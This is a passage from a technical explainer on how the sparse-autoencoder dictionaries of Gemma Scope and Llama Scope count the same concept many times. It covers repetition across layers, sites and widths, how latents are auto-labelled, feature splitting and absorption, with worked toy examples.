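# Duplicate and fragmented concepts in the labelled dictionaries of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

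## Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and what their millions of labels count

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are two public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 for its own Gemma 2 models. A team at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes released Llama Scope that October for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE learns a long list of entries, so researchers also call it a dictionary. The website Neuronpedia publishes short machine-written labels for many entries, such as "downloading files".

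Together the two suites hold about 55 million entries, but that total can count the same concept many times. The two teams trained a separate dictionary for each place in the model and each size, so a model that represents downloading only once could still have an entry for it in dozens of dictionaries, each with its own label. How far the total overstates the number of distinct concepts depends on how common this repetition is and on the test used to decide whether two entries stand for the same concept.

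### Where the dictionaries sit in the model

Gemma and Llama are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers: 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 42 in Gemma 2 9B, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $\ell$

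$$\mathbf{x}_\ell = \mathbf{x}_{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{m}_\ell,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ is the attention output and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ the MLP output. The running sum $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ is the residual stream.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides dictionaries for three sites in a layer: the attention output, taken before the linear map that carries it into the residual stream; the MLP output; and the residual stream after the MLP has added its contribution. The attention dictionaries therefore describe vectors in a different space from the other two, and their directions can't be compared with residual-stream directions simply by measuring an angle. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also covers attention, MLP and residual stream, and adds a transcoder at every layer. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from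 the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the vector it receives.

### What one dictionary computes

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector at one site on one token. An SAE with $M$ units computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $M$ numbers, one per unit, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each remaining number by that unit's own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. A unit is a latent, its column is its decoder direction, and $M$ is the width of the dictionary. In Gemma Scope, training minimises

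$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to $\lambda$ times the number of latents that fire on the token. The average of that number over tokens is the dictionary's L0.

The two suites were trained with different activation functions $\sigma$. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives every latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Llama Scope was trained with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and so fixes the number of active latents in advance. The finished Llama Scope dictionaries were then converted to JumpReLU form.

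In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has width three, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, there are no biases, and every threshold is 4.5. On a token with activation (5, 0), the latents compute 5, 0 and 3. Only the first exceeds the threshold, so the decoder returns 5 × (1, 0) = (5, 0), which matches the activation. On a token with activation (3, 4), the latents compute 3, 4 and 5. Only the third fires, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), again matching the activation. One latent fires on each token, so L0 is 1. The cosine similarity is 0 between the first two directions and 0.8 between the second and third.

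A dictionary with only the first two directions could also rebuild (3, 4), given lower thresholds, but it would need two active latents, so its sparsity penalty would be $2\lambda$ instead of the wider dictionary's $\lambda$. Suppose that the first latent fires on medical text, the second on German text and the third on German medical text. The model may represent two or three concepts here, but the dictionary's width is three either way.

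Lieberum and colleagues called the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that are hypothesized to make up the model's representation. Earlier papers had used "feature" for both.

Real dictionaries are far wider and still very sparse. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a residual-stream dictionary with 16,384 latents has an L0 (the average number of latents active per token) of about 80 and accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the activations, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. Another dictionary at the same layer is 64 times as wide, with more than a million latents, but its L0 is only 107, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*.

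### Adding up the widths

The headline totals of both suites are sums of widths. Llama Scope is the easier one. It has 32 layers with four dictionary positions each, which makes 128 positions, and He and colleagues trained two widths at every position, 32,768 and 131,072. The total is

$$128 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) = 20{,}971{,}520$$

latents in 256 dictionaries. A quarter of them belong to transcoders, so the figure for SAEs in the strict sense is about 15.7 million.

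Gemma Scope is less regular because DeepMind covered all layers at some widths and only a few at others. The table counts each combination of model, layer, site and width once and leaves out transcoders.

| Model | Width and place | Dictionaries | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384, all layers and sites | 78 | 1,277,952 |
| | 65,536, all layers and sites | 78 | 5,111,808 |
| | 32,768, 131,072, 262,144 and 524,288, residual stream, layer 12 | 4 | 950,272 |
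| | 1,048,576, residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 3 | 3,145,728 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384, all layers and sites | 126 | 2,064,384 |
| | 131,072, all layers and sites | 126 | 16,515,072 |
| | 32,768, 65,536, 262,144 and 524,288, residual stream, layer 20 | 4 | 884,736 |
| | 1,048,576, residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 3 | 3,145,728 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 131,072, residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 3 | 393,216 |
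| Gemma 2 9B IT (instruction-tuned) | 16,384 and 131,072, residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 6 | 442,368 |
| **Total** | | **431** | **33,931,264** |

That agrees with Lieberum and colleagues, who describe the suite as having more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million learned features. Its developers never offered 30 million as a count of concepts. The paper adds in brackets "though many features likely overlap", and Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), repeats the caveat word for word.

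The total also depends heavily on decisions about training. Nearly half of it comes from one row, the 126 dictionaries of width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B. If DeepMind had used a width of 65,536 there, as it did for the smaller model, the total would be about 8.3 million lower, but the concepts in Gemma 2 9B would be the same. The total also covers four models, each of which may have its own representation of a given concept.

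It could easily have been larger, too. DeepMind released several versions of each dictionary at different levels of sparsity, over 2,000 sets of weights in all, and the table counts one version of each. The 26 transcoders for Gemma 2 2B would add another 0.4 million latents. (Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's later suite for the Gemma 3 models, is a separate release and does not enter the sum.)

### How a latent gets its label

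Researchers label the latents in these dictionaries after training. They run the language model over a large sample of text, record where each latent fires, then give some of those passages to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short description.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe one such pipeline in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collect activations over 10 million tokens. For each latent, they give the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. At that price, labelling every latent in both suites would cost about $11,000. By contrast, He and colleagues used GPT-4o with the 20 contexts in which a latent fires most strongly.

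Neuronpedia has used several labelling methods. Its older default, described in Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts a method that OpenAI published for labelling individual neurons, in which the explainer receives tokens paired with activation values. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a newer method that also lists the output tokens the latent promotes most and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations, and that asks for very short answers. For one latent at layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, the old method produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one produced "cities". For another latent, at layer 20, the old method gave "citation numbers" and the new one gave "say 8", because the next token was always an 8.

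In all of these recipes, each request covers a single latent. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which records the settings of the newer method, lists 24 tokens around the maximum activation, the top ten output tokens and the maximally activating token, all for that latent. The explainer receives nothing about neighbouring latents or their existing labels. If a hundred latents fire on the word "download", a hundred separate requests go out, and a competent explainer should return much the same answer to each. Very short labels make identical labels even more likely, because there are fewer two-word descriptions than twenty-word ones.

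Scoring does not catch the repetition either. Paulo and colleagues test a label by giving it to a scorer model, which must use it to distinguish passages where the latent fires from passages where it does not. This is a sensible test of the label's accuracy, but two latents that fire on the same passages would both pass it, with the same label and the same score.

### Latents with labels and latents without

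The number of latents in a release also differs from the number that have been labelled. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the whole site had more than 60 million latents and more than 50 million explanations, across 11 models. The number of explanations overstates the number of labelled latents, because one latent can have several explanations. The "downloading files" latent has three, from three explainer models. A latent at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B has the label "con" from one explainer and "science/tech" from another, both written from a passage containing the word "non-consecutively".

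For Gemma Scope, the firmest evidence of labels across whole dictionaries concerns the residual stream. Neuronpedia's *fall update*, from November 2025, lists dictionaries for which the site had rewritten many of the labels with a newer explainer:

- Gemma 2 2B at widths 16K and 65K, on the even-numbered layers from 16 to 24
- Gemma 2 9B at 16K and 131K, on the even-numbered layers from 24 to 32
- Gemma 2 9B IT at 16K and 131K, on layers 9, 20 and 31

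The same table also lists Gemma 2 27B, at layers 10, 22 and 34, as new. That brings the total to 29 dictionaries with just under 2 million latents, about 6 per cent of the suite. Some dictionaries outside this list also have labels. Paulo and colleagues released their labels for Gemma 2 9B dictionaries at the residual stream (16K and 131K) and the MLP output (16K), and Lin ran the newer method on the Gemma 2 2B transcoders from layer 16 to layer 25.

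A page on Neuronpedia is weaker evidence that a dictionary has been labelled. The site hosts the million-latent dictionary at layer 12, for example, and its page *gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-mlp-65k* covers an MLP dictionary at layer 2, but it can host a dictionary without labelling it. Finding one label doesn't show that the whole dictionary is labelled either, since visitors can request a label for any single latent.

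With Llama Scope the labels cluster in an even smaller part of the release. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page offers the residual-stream dictionaries for browsing, and the narrower ones do have labels: Neuronpedia describes one latent at layer 12 as "mentions of official announcements or releases of products, content, or legislation". For the wider dictionary at layer 1, Neuronpedia's *llama3.1-8b · 1-llamascope-res-131k* has only the notice "No Configuration Found". The 32 narrow residual-stream dictionaries hold 1,048,576 latents, which is one in twenty of the suite's total. (Paulo and colleagues labelled latents for Llama 3.1 8B as well, but in dictionaries of their own with 262K latents, a width that Llama Scope does not include.)

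Some latents lack a label because they almost never fire. Neuronpedia computes its Llama Scope examples from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, a little over 3 million tokens in total. If a latent never fires on those prompts, the explainer has no passages to describe. For example, Neuronpedia lists no known activations and no explanation for latent 3329 at layer 30.

The number of latents that fire depends on the text. In the 131K dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15 per cent of the latents in a layer never fired in their 10 million tokens of web text, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a text collection closer to what DeepMind had trained on, the share that never fired dropped to 1 per cent. Most of the latents that seemed dead on the web text therefore respond to text which that sample lacked, and a different kind of text would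 have given many of them a label.

### Three kinds of repetition

Because the dictionaries are trained separately, the same concept can recur across layers and sites. Gemma 2 2B has 78 combinations of layer and site. If a concept were present at all of them, and each dictionary of width 16,384 gave it one latent, the dictionaries of that width alone would contain 78 latents for it, with up to 78 labels.

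The latent labelled "downloading files" is at layer 16 of this model. At layer 20, under an unrelated index number, Neuronpedia lists a latent that the same explainer labelled "download files or links". Both promote the tokens "download", "downloads" and "downloaded". The first fires on 0.126 per cent of tokens and the second on 0.389 per cent, about three times as often, so the later latent may fire on text that is divided among several latents at layer 16. The instruction-tuned 9B model has its own version at layer 9, which Neuronpedia labels "download files and software". In their list of open problems, Lieberum and colleagues asked whether there are persistent features that one can "match up" between adjacent layers.

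Concepts can also recur across dictionaries of different widths. DeepMind trained seven dictionaries, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents each, on the same residual-stream activations after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so the suite decomposes each token's vector in seven ways. A concept common enough to have a latent in the narrowest dictionary is likely to have one in the other six, and the headline total counts all of them.

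The remaining kind occurs *within one dictionary*, where several latents may divide a concept into narrower pieces (feature splitting) or may simply lie close together. In a single Gemma 2 2B transcoder at layer 20, latent 16269 is labelled "Scientific references" and latent 16317 is labelled "research/citations". They may respond to different parts of a citation, but the labels are too coarse to show whether they do. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues report a larger cluster of 36 similar latents on the theme of threats to humanity, drawn from the dictionaries at one layer. The suite has only eight dictionaries per layer, so at least one must contain several of these latents.

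## Why a concept reappears at layer after layer

A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting anything, so a concept that has a latent at one layer, such as "downloading files", is likely to have another latent a few layers later. Suppose layer 5 adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the stream on some token. That vector disappears only if the attention or MLP part of a later layer adds something close to $-\mathbf{v}$ on the same token. Otherwise, the activations used to train the layer-6 dictionary still contain a direction that is already in the layer-5 dictionary. The training loss doesn't refer to other layers, so the layer-6 dictionary learns the direction again, under an unrelated index number. The explainer receives one latent at a time, so it describes the direction again too.

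A two-dimensional example shows what can happen to a direction between layers. After layer 5, the model represents downloading and legal text, and after layer 6 it also represents the end of a list.

| Text | Stream after layer 5 | Layer 6 adds | Stream after layer 6 | New direction | Best cosine similarity with a layer-5 direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
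| Legal text | (0, 5) | (3, −1) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| End of a list | (0, 0) | (0, −5) | (0, −5) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The downloading direction persists, the legal one rotates, and the list one is new. Activations can't be negative, so the layer-6 dictionary can't represent (0, −1) as a negative multiple of the old legal direction. With one latent per direction, the two dictionaries hold five latents and five labels for three concepts. Counting latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 as the same would give four concepts, and a cut-off of 0.7 would give three.

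Real layers inherit much of their content from earlier ones. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from earlier to later layers of Gemma 2 9B and Pythia-1.4B, an open research model. The maps explained a large fraction of the variance in the later activations, though in Gemma the fraction fell as the layers got further apart. The team then trained dictionaries only on what the maps failed to predict. On Pythia, with 80 latents active per token, the average cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its most similar other direction fell from 0.222 to 0.189. This modest drop is consistent with ordinary dictionaries using some of their latents for inherited material.

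Layers also remove content from the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is removing existing content, a positive value that it is strengthening that content, and a value near zero that it is writing something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of the Llama Scope model, most layers in the first half tended to remove content, with a switch to strengthening around the middle. This would make copies of a concept last for more layers in the second half. However, the measurement comes from ten maths problems, and a single average per layer can hide a layer that removes one concept while writing another.

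### The same concept at several sites

Suppose that in the example the MLP makes all of layer 6's additions. Its output is then (3, −1) on legal text and (0, −5) at the end of a list, and a dictionary trained on that output needs a latent for each, which brings the total to seven latents for three concepts. The two list latents at layer 6 have identical directions. The two legal latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.32, because the MLP latent represents the change and the other represents the result, but they fire on the same text and would probably get the same label. If attention brings the information "this is a contract" from an earlier token, an attention dictionary can have another latent for it.

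In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced such copies through Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each residual-stream latent, they looked for the closest decoder direction in the stream before the layer, in the MLP output and in the attention output. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries can't be compared with the residual ones in this way, so the team trained replacements. If only the earlier stream contains a close direction, the layer has probably passed the latent along. If only the MLP or attention output contains one, the latent is probably new at that layer. If both the earlier stream and one of these outputs do, the layer has probably processed something that was already there, and the suite then has at least three latents for it across one layer.

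To check these readings against activations, Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which of the closest latents were active with the target. From layer 16 on, a growing share of active latents had an active predecessor only in the earlier stream, while the share with an active predecessor only in the MLP output fell after layer 18. Labels in the last third of the model are therefore more likely to restate earlier ones. Latents with an attention predecessor were rare. The team saw a roughly similar pattern in Llama Scope, which makes it less likely that this rarity was an artefact of the team's own attention dictionaries.

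A latent's direction alone does not always show what a layer does with it. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a residual-stream latent and an MLP latent together predict a latent in the stream after the layer (the target). They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. They found 38,125 strong cases between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. In 88 per cent of these, the earlier residual latent and the MLP latent both had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target.

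Most of those cases may not be missed duplicates, because a latent for one concept can help activate a latent for another. The high-similarity cases are more relevant to repetition across sites. When the similarity between the MLP latent and the target reached 0.7, removing the MLP latent had a strong effect 70 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that the MLP writes a direction and the residual dictionary then learns it again. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, using Gemma Scope 2, the share of strong cases below 0.7 on both measures was lower, at 54 per cent.

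### Why the copies are inexact

Adding a vector $\mathbf{u}$ to the stream changes its squared length to

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{u} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} + \lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the stream gets longer unless $\mathbf{u}$ points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) says that addition alone creates a bias towards growth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length grows by about 8 per cent per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 11 per cent in GPT-2 small. Over the layers analysed, it rose by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in GPT-2.

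Growth in the residual stream's length can make a latent stop firing, even though growth alone doesn't change the stream's direction. If a concept contributes a component of length 5 to a stream of length 50, at right angles to the rest, it accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length. If the stream grows to 75 and the component stays at 5, that share falls to 0.4 per cent. In a TopK dictionary, where only $K$ latents can fire, the concept's latent may then be too weak to fire, although the model has not removed the concept.

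The direction changes because of what later layers add. If layer 6 adds vectors unrelated to legal text, they vary from one legal passage to the next and roughly average out, so the direction that a dictionary learns hardly moves. If it adds (3, −1) whenever the text is legal, the dictionary learns the direction of the sum. These rotations can accumulate. The rotation in this example leaves a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the first version and the second, and another rotation of the same size in the same direction leaves 0.28 between the first and the third. For this reason, Laptev and colleagues match only consecutive layers and then chain the matches.

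### How many latents persist

The most detailed early measurements come from Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and an existing set of residual-stream dictionaries with 24,576 latents each. Over 10 million tokens they compared every latent with every latent at the next layer, using four measures:

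- Pearson correlation, which is high if the two activations rise and fall together
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does
- sufficiency, the share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires
- necessity, the share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires

A latent counted as passing through to the next layer if its correlation with some latent there was at least 0.95. By that test, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80 per cent in the later layers. One chain of latents that did pass through responds to panic. It has six latents, one at each layer from 0 to 5, and the correlation between each latent and the next is between 0.96 and 0.99. No two of the six labels are the same, so a search for identical labels would have missed the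 repetition. The labels range from "Terms related to panic and anxiety" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis".

An experimenter set the 0.95 threshold by reading pairs of machine-written descriptions and adjusting the cut-off until it seemed to separate equivalent latents from merely similar ones. Some of those descriptions were wrong. For example, the explainer described one latent as concerning padding or cushioning when it fired on the words "pad" and "pads". Errors like that make true copies look different, so the threshold may be stricter than necessary.

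A latent with no near-copy at the next layer may still have related latents there. Balcells and colleagues found latents that resemble logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia fires almost only when two layer-1 latents do, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This looks like an AND, but it shows only that the later latent requires both earlier ones, not that the two together are enough to activate it. In an OR-like case, two layer-0 latents for names containing "Life" combine into one latent for the word. Other latents become more specific. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in courts, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. The paper gives examples of all these patterns but doesn't report what share of latents follow each one, so the examples can't be used to correct a count.

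The team also checked whether latents that disappeared showed up in the next dictionary's reconstruction error, and found no sign of them. They suggest that such latents split or merge. If so, some of the latents that "appear" at a layer represent content that earlier latents already represented, but divide it differently.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a much looser test to the same GPT-2 dictionaries and to Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as transformed if no decoder direction at the next layer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with its own. In Gemma, 83 per cent of latents were transformed between layers 0 and 1 and 52 per cent between layers 1 and 2, but fewer than 5 per cent were at later steps. The most persistent pairs also had more similar labels, with an average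 similarity of 0.61 against 0.32 for other pairs. Laptev and colleagues cite earlier work on SAE Match, a method that pairs latents by their weights, which also found that most residual-stream latents change little between layers.

For the later layers of GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues put persistence at 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent under the stricter correlation test. The model and the dictionaries are the same, so the gap comes from the test. A cut-off of 0.3 would accept the two legal latents at layer 6 of the example, which score 0.32, but it could also accept pairs that are merely related. A residual stream also does not guarantee persistence. In Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, Kendiukhov found that only 2 to 3 per cent of latents matched one at the adjacent layer (*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but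 minimal regulatory logic*, 2026).

### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided the matching problem in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training a single dictionary on the residual stream of all layers. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, whereas a crosscoder takes vectors from several layers as input at once. A latent therefore keeps the same index throughout the model and can fire at one layer, several or none. The team worked mainly with Pythia models and allowed 32 active latents per vector. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones.

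To test this, they measured the variance of the layer at which a latent fires, weighting each layer by how strongly the latent fires there. Over 10 million tokens, the average latent's variance was between 54 and 88 per cent of the variance for all latents together. If each latent had fired at only one layer, its variance would have been zero. On a single token, however, a latent's variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all tokens. For an individual prompt, most active latents fired at just one layer.

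Both results hold if a latent fires at different layers on different tokens. Suppose it fires equally strongly at layers 3 and 4 on one token and at layers 9 and 10 on another. The variance within each token is 0.25. Over all four layers the mean is 6.5 and the variance is 9.25, so the single-token share is 0.25 / 9.25, or 2.7 per cent. If the latent instead fired from layer 3 to layer 10 on every token, the share would be 100 per cent. A downloading latent might fire at different layers on different tokens if the word "download" is enough to identify the topic early in the model, while "click here to get the file" is recognisable only after attention has brought in the context.

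This complicates the picture of a signal that layer 5 writes and every later layer carries forward. The model seems to reuse directions across layers more than it keeps them active on any one token. Separately trained dictionaries would still list such a direction at both layer 4 and layer 10, and it would arguably still be one concept. But a test that compares activations token by token would find little overlap between the two latents, while a test that compares decoder directions would match them. This may partly explain why the correlation and cosine tests disagree so much on GPT-2, although the difference in strictness could be enough on its own.

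Rotation might also make latents switch off early. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a tuned lens, a learned map from each layer's vectors to the final layer's representation. Single-token activity spread over somewhat more layers, but the spread over many tokens fell, to around 40 per cent of the total, so rotation doesn't seem to be the main cause. They also searched the shared dictionary for duplicate latents that might serve the same function at different layers. Pairs with very similar decoder directions were rare compared with a control made of noisy copies, though this check would miss a copy that had rotated a long way.

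The team also ran the method on Gemma 2 2B and found broadly similar patterns. They used a single dictionary of 147,456 latents for all 26 layers, about a third as many latents as Gemma Scope's 26 residual-stream dictionaries of width 16,384 have combined. The researchers chose that width, so it doesn't estimate the number of concepts. The dictionary was also a poor substitute for the model's own activations. Replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 1.48, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 for the Pythia models.

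## Why a wider dictionary gives one concept several latents

A concept can also get several labels at a single layer and site through feature splitting. Where a narrow dictionary has one latent for a broad concept, a wider one may have several, each firing on part of the text that the single latent fires on. The usual example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. For a small one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) lists the three as digits in base64, letters in base64 and ASCII characters in base64 (strings that decode to ordinary text).

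All three labels would mention base64, but the latents aren't interchangeable. Tokenisers tend to join neighbouring digits into one token, so a letter usually follows a token made of digits, and distinguishing digits from letters can help a model predict the next token. Whether this makes one concept or three depends partly on how "concept" is defined.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) distinguish splitting from what they call feature families. A feature family is a broad parent latent and several narrower child latents in the same dictionary. They found both in dictionaries trained on embeddings (one vector per text) of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. To trace splits, they matched each latent in the larger dictionary to the latent in the smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. This method always returns a match,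 even when the smaller dictionary has no real counterpart, so a match alone doesn't show that a concept has split.

### Why combinations lower the loss

Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. The model represents each input as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The six vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A dictionary can reconstruct these inputs perfectly in two ways.

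| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| Latents active per input | 2 | 1 |
| Loss with Gemma Scope's penalty | $2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Typical labels | "red", "squares" | "red squares" |

The combined latents halve the loss, so training favours them when the dictionary has room for nine latents, even though the model represents only six things. The gap widens with more values. For example, ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones. "Red squares" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the narrow dictionary's "red" and only 0.5 with "red circles", so a strict cut-off would count all three as different.

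Llama Scope's TopK training has no $\lambda$, but it creates a similar incentive. At both widths, up to 50 latents can be active per token, and a combined latent frees one of those slots for another latent.

A combined latent also competes for space with concepts that the dictionary doesn't yet contain. If two known concepts occur together on a fraction $q$ of tokens, a latent for the pair lowers the average loss by $q\lambda$. If a missing concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of length $m$ at right angles to everything already learned, a latent for it removes an error of $m^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ on those tokens, which lowers the average loss by $p(m^2 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, a latent for a pair that occurs on 1 per cent of tokens lowers the loss more than a latent for any missing concept that occurs on fewer than about one token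 in 900. A wider dictionary may therefore add latents for common combinations before it adds latents for rare concepts.

### Gemma Scope's ladder of widths

Lieberum and colleagues thought it plausible that wide dictionaries behave this way, and they built part of Gemma Scope to study it. They used matching sparsity coefficients ($\lambda$) across six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288, for the residual-stream dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Differences between these dictionaries at each layer should therefore come mainly from width, though the team trained the narrowest on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion. The million-latent dictionaries at these layers are not part of this comparison because the team used a different range of $\lambda$ for them.

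On the 9B ladder, most latents fire less often as the width grows, largely because a similar number of active latents per token is spread over a larger dictionary. With an L0 of about 50, the average latent fires on 0.31 per cent of tokens at width 16,384 and on 0.0095 per cent at width 524,288. The average would fall by the same factor whether the extra latents represented pieces of old concepts or rare new ones, so firing rates alone can't measure splitting. A cluster of latents that fire very often remained as the width grew, which suggests that extra width doesn't break up every common latent.

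Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but this doesn't show whether the extra latents represent combinations or new concepts, since both would improve reconstruction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also notes that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

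### When splitting is wasteful

Sparsity favours combined latents whenever there is room for them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a different criterion, description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit a dictionary's account of a token. For a dictionary of width $M$, an upper bound is roughly

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M),$$

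where $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of each active latent and $\log_2 M$ is the number needed to identify it. Each doubling of width costs one more bit per active latent. From the bottom of Gemma Scope's ladder to the top, $\log_2 M$ rises from 14 to 19. With 7 bits for each strength, L0 would have to fall from 50 to about 40 for the wider dictionary to break even.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the idea to two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent for each concept, or three mutually exclusive latents for A alone, B alone, and both together. The table compares these options when each concept occurs on 10 per cent of tokens, using the entropy of each latent as the number of bits needed to encode it.

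| A and B together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both rows, but it shortens the description only when the concepts usually occur together. On this view, a latent for "German medical text" is wasteful if the two concepts occur together no more often than by chance.

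Description length still doesn't measure how many concepts a model represents. By the same calculation, the nine colour-shape latents need 4.5 bits per input and the six separate ones need 5.5, because a colour and a shape always occur together. The nine latents are therefore the shorter code, even though the model represents only six concepts.

The criterion does penalise extreme splitting. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending the raw activations. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token sequence. The bound then gives about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The ranking against the ordinary dictionary is the same.)

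They also trained dictionaries of different widths on images of handwritten digits, holding the reconstruction error fixed. Narrow dictionaries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

### How absorption works

Absorption comes from the same incentive but is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the word "short" and the concept "starts with S". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction $\mathbf{s}$ and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{w}$. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$.

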